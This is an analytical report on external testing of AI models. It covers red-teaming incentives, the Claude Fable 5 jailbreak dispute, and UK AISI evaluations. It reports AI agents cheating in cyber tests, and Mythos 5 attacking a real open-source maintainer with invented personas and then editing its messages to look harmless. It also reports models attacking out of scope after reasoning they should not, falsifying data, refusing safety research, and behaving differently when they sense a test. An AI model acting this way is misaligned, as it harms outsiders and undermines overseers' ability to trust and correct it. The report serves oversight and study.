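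A private firm also needs repeat business. According to Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*, the company sells testing and protection to the leading AI developers and other businesses. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises that the firm has more external evaluation citations than any other red-teaming company. Developers decide which firms to cite in their system cards, so a firm that embarrasses a client risks losing publicity as well as a contract.

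Irregular has also raised about $80 million from investors including Sequoia, which praised the "unprecedented access" the firm gets from working inside AI companies. Those companies can end that access. None of this shows that Irregular or Gray Swan has softened a finding, but both have something to lose if a developer is unhappy with their work.

Commercial interests can also push testers to exaggerate. Companies that sell protection, such as F5 and Gray Swan, may attract customers by showing how easily models break. Testers, including those in government, may also hope to join a developer, which could lead them to avoid an argument over a bad result or to try to impress the company by finding a serious flaw.

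### Reputation, bounties and independent funding

Private testers can argue that their reputation keeps them honest, because a firm that gives a weak product a clean report will look incompetent when someone else breaks it. This incentive works only if the public knows who tested the product and what they concluded, and it works less well when developers have few firms to choose from.

The aftermath of Irregular's error shows how hard it is to judge whether reputation has this effect. OpenAI said it looked forward to continuing the partnership, which may mean that a serious mistake does little harm to a well-connected firm. But Irregular had notified OpenAI of the incident, and dropping the firm after that might have taught other testers to hide their mistakes.

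Bounties give testers a more direct reason to find failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 competition, but participants won prizes for breaking models, and every model failed. The models were anonymous during the competition (Gray Swan, 2025), so although Anthropic's Claude models did best, participants had no easy way to favour a sponsor. Because UK AISI had a role in appeals, the developers did not make the final decision on disputed attacks.

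A bounty run by the developer has fewer of these protections. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one that OpenAI launched in April 2026, with $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak and smaller awards for partial successes at OpenAI's discretion. Someone who expects another team to find a universal jailbreak first has little reason to start.

The 2025 competition's prize pool came to less than $3 per successful attack. That may be enough for people who enjoy the challenge or want practice, but it gave a professional with a valuable new method little financial reason to reveal it there.

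Testing that the developer does not fund avoids some of these problems. FAR.AI reached the models on its leaderboard through interfaces open to paying customers, so the developers did not choose the tester or set the scope. It sent them an unredacted report before publication and asked for factual corrections, so they could object but had no veto. However, FAR.AI had previously worked with OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, to red-team GPT-5. Independent funding also does not give testers access to classifier scores or unreleased models.

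These results can't show how much payment matters, because the testers differed in methods and access as well as funding. The taxpayer-funded UK AISI and the non-profit FAR.AI reached different results on GPT-5.5, more likely because of differences in method and access than because of money.

A developer could test for bias by giving the same product, access and time to two teams, one that it hired and one chosen and paid by someone else. If the hired teams found fewer weaknesses across many pairs, that would be good evidence that selection or payment affected the results. A single comparison would prove little, since one team might be better or luckier.

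## Claude Fable 5: tests before release and a bypass reported after it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, which had cybersecurity safeguards and was open to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

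The safeguards had to restrict a strong ability to write software exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable Claude model on general sale.

Anthropic modelled Fable 5's screening for hacking requests on its two-stage Constitutional Classifiers. The first stage is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. On most of Anthropic's products, Opus 4.8 answers requests that the safeguards block. Anthropic tested the safeguards by having the model build exploits for part of the Chrome browser, and they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic had weighted the classifiers' training data towards long tasks because it considers these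 the main route to widespread abuse. The classifiers have less evidence to assess when someone needs only a short answer.

### The 1,000 hours of testing

Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It added that outside red-teaming organisations had also found none that worked on long agentic tasks, "although the UK AISI has made progress towards one" in a brief first test. Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to find that it could stop attackers before they did large-scale damage.

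The system card gives much more detail about who attacked what:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | One exploit of a Firefox flaw, success on several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
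| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Not specified | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful single-turn request answered |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single-turn requests, partial success on agentic tasks |

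The 1,000 hours come from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and by a probe trained on the same data but fitted to Opus 4.8. Nobody timed the participants; Anthropic estimated that 100,000 attempts represented "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort", which became "over 1,000 hours" in the launch post. The launch post doesn't mention that the bounty used a different model, and Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented the bounty as a test of whether Fable 5's guardrails held.

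Using Opus 4.8 was a reasonable way to allow thousands of attempts before Fable 5 was public, and Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the two set-ups were not identical. But the set-ups differed in their models as well as their probes, and a more capable model may understand more of the disguised requests that a classifier misses.

The private bounty did test Fable 5, but it was small. If a submission took as long as an attempt in the public bounty, 2,000 submissions would amount to about 20 hours of testing. By the simplified formula for a failed search, finding nothing in 20 hours rules out only rates above roughly one universal jailbreak every seven hours. Anthropic later replaced the bounty with hourly paid work, partly because the bounty was so hard that participants might have lost interest.

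Participants in both bounties lacked tools a serious attacker would want. They had no access to the programming interface, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and could take up to 400 turns on a task. It got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its earlier models could usually do, so failures were probably due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. This is good evidence of an improvement over Opus 4.8, though it comes from the developer.

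### UK AISI's unfinished test

UK AISI tested the final version of the safeguards with both manual and automated methods. Within a few hours, its red team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single-turn requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the testers had extended it to agentic work, where the model sometimes completed several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get the model to finish a long task, but they were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

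Anthropic printed these findings in the system card in the institute's own words. In the launch post, it described them only as "progress" and didn't mention that the jailbreak already worked on single-turn requests. A few lines later, it reported that Fable 5 had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-turn requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. Both results can be true, because the partner tried known techniques and UK AISI's experts developed their own. But someone who read only the launch post would have thought the safeguards held best against single-turn requests.

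Whether UK AISI's attack counts as a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. In a footnote to the launch post, Anthropic defined one as a method that lets someone use the model as if its safeguards were absent. The attack fell short of that because it couldn't reliably complete long tasks. It might have counted as universal for single-turn requests under FAR.AI's looser three-quarters threshold, but the system card doesn't give the success rate needed to check.

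UK AISI warned against treating its times as a measure of the safeguards' strength. It had worked on a short schedule and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, so a team with better-prepared tools might have been faster. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". When UK AISI reported, its team had spent little more than two days on the safeguards, too short a time to show whether they met that standard.

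### The order of 12 June

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

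Accounts of Friday differ. An official said the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions and cited a national security threat without explaining it. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls, the rules that restrict which goods and technologies foreigners may receive, and covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

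In its statement that day, Anthropic repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It named UK AISI among those who had tried but did not mention the institute's partial success. It also wrote that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning non-universal jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". This is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's report of malicious tasks that ran for several steps, unless Anthropic meant harm outside a test or was counting only reports since the launch.

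### Three accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, made most of the administration's case on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration would lift the order once the jailbreak was fixed. Reece (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the government had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that a company with Anthropic's reputation for safety would not cooperate. Sacks denied that earlier disputes between Anthropic and the Department of Defense had played a part.

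Anthropic called the bypass narrow and non-universal. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which this method found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that if the government recalled models over findings like this, new releases across the industry would essentially stop.

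Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, went further after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask and that the model had done what it was meant to do. In her view, defenders can't keep up with attackers without this kind of help from AI models. *The Once and Future Fable 3 Fix This Code*, a commentary fiercely critical of the order, takes her response as proof that there was no jailbreak and describes her as the only outside expert known to have seen the report. Her view is informed, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, so her view is not a substitute for publishing it.

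Anthropic's later description suggests that something had gone wrong. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the company called the finding a "reported bypass" and a borderline case. It listed finding security vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers block, even though defenders also make them. If Fable 5 found vulnerabilities when asked in a particular way, it handled a request that the safeguards were supposed to pass to Opus 4.8. The request may have been ordinary defensive work, as Moussouris said, and still have got past a safeguard that Anthropic had deliberately made too strict.

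In one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail included in the June 30 account but not in the first statement. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration. Several weaker models could also find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

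These comparisons are strong evidence that the demonstration was not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the method, because Amazon's researchers may have used it on easy targets when it would also have worked on hard ones. The commentary proposes an experiment to settle this. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos 5 could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They would then try the method on Fable 5 without knowing where the flaw was, and compare the results with attempts on the two weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the bypass would add little to what attackers already had. Anthropic's June 30 post reports no such experiment, and the government based its public case on the existence of a jailbreak rather than on what the jailbreak could do.

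This is why "no universal jailbreak found" could be accurate on 12 June without addressing the government's concern. A bypass that works on only one kind of task is harmless if the task is trivial, but a criminal who needs only that task does not need a universal jailbreak. Because Mythos 5 is so good at hacking, a narrow bypass that gave access to its full ability to find flaws could be worse than a universal jailbreak of a much weaker model.

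The government and Anthropic also disagreed about who should bear the risk while they found out. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. The commentary, despite its view of the evidence, agrees that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down first and argued afterwards, if only so that companies would do the same when a future request was better founded. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

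Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's researchers wrote the report, but it is unclear whether they began the work on their own initiative. An anonymous source told the commentary's author that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. According to the commentary, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's chief executive had discussed only broader concerns about AI with the White House. Amazon would not discuss the details, but said that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

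At about the same time, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator separately claimed to have got harmful cybersecurity and chemistry material from Fable 5, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards.

### The repair and the return

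The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. In between, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The company gives no figure for variations on the method.

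Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, adding to the wide safety margin that Fable 5 already had. If Moussouris is right about what Amazon's researchers asked for, the classifier now blocks some requests that defenders need to make, though Opus 4.8 will still accept them.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say when CAISI tested the old version, how long it spent or what it tried. The company's June 12 statement mentions red-teaming with "the US government" before the launch. The system card does not name CAISI among the testers of the cybersecurity safeguards, though CAISI may have been the unnamed partner. If CAISI judged the old safeguards strong before June 12, one part of the government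 restricted a product whose protections another part had praised. If it tested them only afterwards, its view may have helped to end the restriction.

Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share the safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks for independent testing. It opened a channel for researchers to report suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, and published a draft of the scale in July.

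On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI searched for one in July using public techniques and found none. But Anthropic gave no update on the attack that UK AISI had been extending when the model went on sale. The order may have interrupted that work, because it applied to foreign nationals outside the United States and made no public exception for the British testers.

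## Government tests of how models behave when they act on their own

Developers also claim that their models do what they are told and no more. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-6 Astra as stronger than its predecessor at "staying within its authorized scope". This claim matters even when every user is honest, because an agent that a company asks to speed up a slow database might delete records to do it.

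Safeguards against misuse do little about this because they are designed to detect people with harmful aims. The request in the example is harmless, so neither refusal training nor a classifier is likely to block it. A cybersecurity classifier that monitors the model's actions can still stop an attack, whether a criminal or the model thought of it. But it would miss the deleted records, and it doesn't make the model less inclined to overstep. UK AISI switched off the cybersecurity classifiers to measure that inclination in GPT-6 Astra.

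### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, including safety research. A model that secretly did this work badly could weaken the safeguards of later models. UK AISI tests for this as part of its alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. In November 2025 it published findings on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, according to its list of posts.

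A case study tested four models, including the last two of these, as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. Nexairi Mentis, a website that summarised the study, reports that UK AISI confirmed no sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, objecting to its direction or scope, or to taking part in their own training. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher knows about it, but a company that depends on the model still loses its help.

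UK AISI updated the method for newer models in April 2026 and later used this set of tests on GPT-6 Astra. It found no sabotage and very few refusals, according to OpenAI's system card. However, a test could easily miss rare misconduct. The same card reports that Apollo Research, the non-profit, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 500 runs would have a 43 percent chance of finding no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, which even a small test would have detected.

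### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability tests. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by hacking into a simulated system. It may attack only certain targets and must follow the task's rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking those limits to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone.

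The analysis covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) puts the number of runs at 475 per model. An automated monitor read the models' reasoning and actions in each run. All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, or about 67 of 475, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

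Some models cheated by searching the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. UK AISI takes this as a sign that training methods matter a good deal.

When UK AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. A developer that relies on models' later answers or on their written reasoning will therefore undercount misconduct. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI in the US, examine the same problem in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

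One case in UK AISI's analysis came close to a security breach. The institute had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model tried to get into the institute's testing infrastructure by running code on an outside internet service. This set off a security alert. The attempt failed because the infrastructure was well protected, and UK AISI has since strengthened those protections. The institute published this account on 21 July, four days before a more serious incident began.

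### Nineteen actions on the live internet

The incident happened during the July test in which UK AISI had deliberately given models internet access. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cybersecurity classifiers turned off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

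Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would recur, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by Mythos 5.

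In that effort, the agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the real target may use. It proposed a change containing the code to an open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

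UK AISI's December 2025 report found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the models tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. UK AISI later said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no cybersecurity classifiers attacked real targets. UK AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within scope. But some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly, and the other five models took no such action in their 44 runs. The test conditions explain how the attacks could happen, but much of the difference between models remains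 unexplained.

The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the versions tested were not available to the general public. Customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but only with its classifiers on. OpenAI promised in August to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk tests. Anthropic examined the records with UK AISI and published its own analysis. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

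### Whether Mythos 5 mistook people for simulations

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was deceiving as "personas" that were part of the test. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with another AI model simulating the results of its actions. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would be in scope and whom it would harm.

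With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", after which the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model may give less weight to an instruction in a summary than to one from the user, but lack of information can't explain these results.

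Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 gave bad arguments more often than the other models they compared, and all the clearly bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file.

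The researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training details that could confirm this. Their method also depends on what models write about themselves. The gap between answers and conduct was clear in three of the seven models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, and it appeared in six when they asked about harm. Either way, a developer can't determine how an agent will behave on a hard task by asking it whether an action would be wrong.

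### Simulated supply-chain attacks

UK AISI also turned the July incident into a test it could run before a model's release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. The model is working on a difficult hacking challenge after many failed attempts, and its internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulate everything the model sees, so it cannot reach any real system.

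In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the challenge in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A run counted as a completed attack if the model tried to deliver malicious code. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release with its cybersecurity classifiers off, and thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. It also designed the scenarios to elicit such attacks, so the rates do not estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use.

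The instructions listed the networks that the model could attack, which did not include the public internet. Souly and colleagues then added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where Astra had overstepped most often in early tests, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Loose instructions therefore seem to account for many of the attacks. But Astra sometimes attacked a target after identifying it as out of scope in its reasoning, and the clearer wording did not always prevent this.

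Astra also asked for permission in 82 percent of runs in these scenarios. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A human supervisor might have refused Astra's requests, so the test may overstate the danger in products where a person answers such requests.

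Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the test on eight models. The last column gives the main reason in each model's reasoning for not completing an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 percent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | Practical obstacles |
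| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. It mostly stopped because it couldn't find a way to succeed, so it might attack if an attack were easier or the model were more capable.

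### OpenAI's tests of the same model

OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion in its system card, where it described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, largely on the basis of its own tests. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the flag in nearby infrastructure that they were not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, the models encountered a warning or were denied access during an office task. Sol tried to get around this in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

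Both sets of results can be accurate, because OpenAI's decoys were part of the test set-up, while UK AISI's targets appeared to belong to strangers on the internet. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, though not in this test. Astra may have learned not to interfere with a test's own systems without learning to avoid those of outsiders. OpenAI cautions that its decoy test covered only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would respect every limit.

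OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This test resembles ordinary work more closely than a hacking challenge. But OpenAI judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra's lower count could therefore partly reflect misconduct that the monitor missed.

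In the system card, OpenAI reported that an early version of UK AISI's test found 60 attacks in 499 runs, and 2 in 500 after UK AISI clarified the scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, pointed out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out these results. A customer who read only the announcement would have learned that Astra was better behaved, but not that a government tester had found it attempting attacks.

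### When a model recognises a test

All the simulated results share a weakness, because the model may notice that it is being tested. UK AISI separates two forms of this awareness, which bias the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects to do no harm, so the test would exaggerate the danger. If it suspects that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than it otherwise would, and the test would understate the danger.

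Simulation awareness mainly affects the results for Astra. In the test of eight models, Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the others. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident. Astra's higher attack rate may be partly due to a correct belief that nobody would be hurt.

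But the July incident is a reason not to dismiss the result. Mythos 5 stated that its targets were simulated while it was attacking real people, so a similar statement from Astra doesn't show that it would hold back in a real situation. Astra also invented evidence for its suspicions. It once claimed that a file's digital fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it actually had the correct 64.

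The other form, evaluation awareness, makes the newer Claude models hard to judge. In only 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Later Anthropic models, which rarely or never completed an attack, raised the possibility much more often. UK AISI says it can't tell whether completed attacks fell from 60 percent to almost zero because Anthropic fixed the problem or because its newer models are better at spotting this kind of test.

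Apollo had the same difficulty with Astra. In 50.6 percent of samples at maximum effort, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct in its three-day test were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Testers can try to remove clues that a model is being tested. In UK AISI's simulation, another AI model simulates the computer network, and its mistakes can reveal the test. Souly and colleagues gave this simulator tools for details it tended to get wrong, such as digital fingerprints. When the tested model noticed an error, the simulator could rewind the conversation and produce a better response. The researchers also started most runs from a summary of earlier work, so that the tested model seemed to be many hours into a real task.

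After these changes, Astra attacked in 29 percent of runs, up from 12 percent in the version OpenAI published. If Astra attacked only because it recognized the simulation, a more convincing simulation should have lowered the rate. But UK AISI changed other parts of the test at the same time, and Astra still called its results fabricated in most runs.

Another approach is to exclude runs in which a model mentions being tested. When OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this method misses runs in which a model suspects a test but doesn't write that down. When asked afterwards what the supply-chain test was for, Mythos 5 said it was at least partly an alignment test in 45 percent of cases, far more often than it had raised the idea while working. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

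Real computer systems can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on OpenClaw, an AI agent it had run in a sandbox, an isolated part of its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity.

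Testing a model with live internet access removes the need to imitate the outside world, but the July incident showed that it can put outsiders at risk. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI ran a later test of Astra's hacking ability with the internet off. This protects outsiders, but it also means the test can't show whether Astra would have left them alone.

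## Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI and UK AISI each published an account of the supply-chain attacks that GPT-6 Astra attempted in testing, so readers could compare the two. Often, though, the developer's account of an outside test is the only one readers have.

### From a private report to a system card

A tester usually reports a flaw to the developer first, in enough detail for engineers to reproduce the attack. The developer judges how serious the flaw is and decides whether to fix it before launch and whether to let the tester check the fix. It then chooses how much of this to describe in the system card. A contracted tester can publish its own account only if its agreement with the developer allows it.

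OpenAI says it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It used that phrase both in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which developers describe their safety practices, and in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. OpenAI decides what is relevant, and readers can't see what it left out.

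This discretion matters more when a developer uses several testers. Suppose five teams independently test a product with a serious weakness, and each has an even chance of finding it. The chance that at least one team misses it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. A developer free to choose which tests to summarise could almost always publish an accurate summary of a clean result, even though the product is unsafe.

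OpenAI does publish embarrassing results. In its system card for GPT-5.6, it disclosed that UK AISI had broken the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing. But readers can't rule out selective reporting without a complete list of the outside tests, including those with unpublished results. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to name their outside testers, but it gave them the option of answering that they preferred not to.

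### METR's agreements with OpenAI

METR discloses the conditions under which it publishes. In a "note on independence" at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff "required review and approval of this post" because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR's report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has the same note, and its GPT-5 report also has one.

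A right of approval is stronger than the right OpenAI describes in its general account of outside testing, where it says it supports testers in publishing more detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Such a review lets a company ask for specific changes, while a right of approval also lets it block the whole text or delay it until after a launch.

Lucas Sato, who answered readers' questions on METR's behalf, wrote that METR had cut three kinds of material from its GPT-5 report: details and wording from the assurance checklist that OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as a robust form of oversight.

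The cuts to the checklist probably matter most, because METR had relied on OpenAI's answers for facts it couldn't observe. Readers know the answers reassured METR but can't fully judge how probing the questions were or how directly OpenAI answered them.

Readers also have to take METR's word that the cuts were harmless, and METR first gave that assurance in a text that OpenAI had approved. But OpenAI also approved the GPT-5.6 Sol report, in which METR wrote that the model often cheated, so the company evidently doesn't remove every unwelcome finding.

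Testers have full control over what they publish when they need nothing from the developer. FAR.AI, for example, could publish its leaderboard report over the companies' objections, but it had only the access to the models that any paying customer has.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access and control over their conclusions. Under their proposal, a company could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the findings. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. A director who read both versions could notice if the public one hid a serious failure, but the regulator would be the only recipient of the full report with no stake in the company's reputation.

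### System cards beside testers' own accounts

When the developer and the tester both publish, the developer's version is sometimes clearer. METR's GPT-5 report didn't specify which version of the model METR had tested. Sato later said it was GPT-5-thinking, agreed that the report should have specified this, and referred readers to OpenAI's system card, which was clearer about the version.

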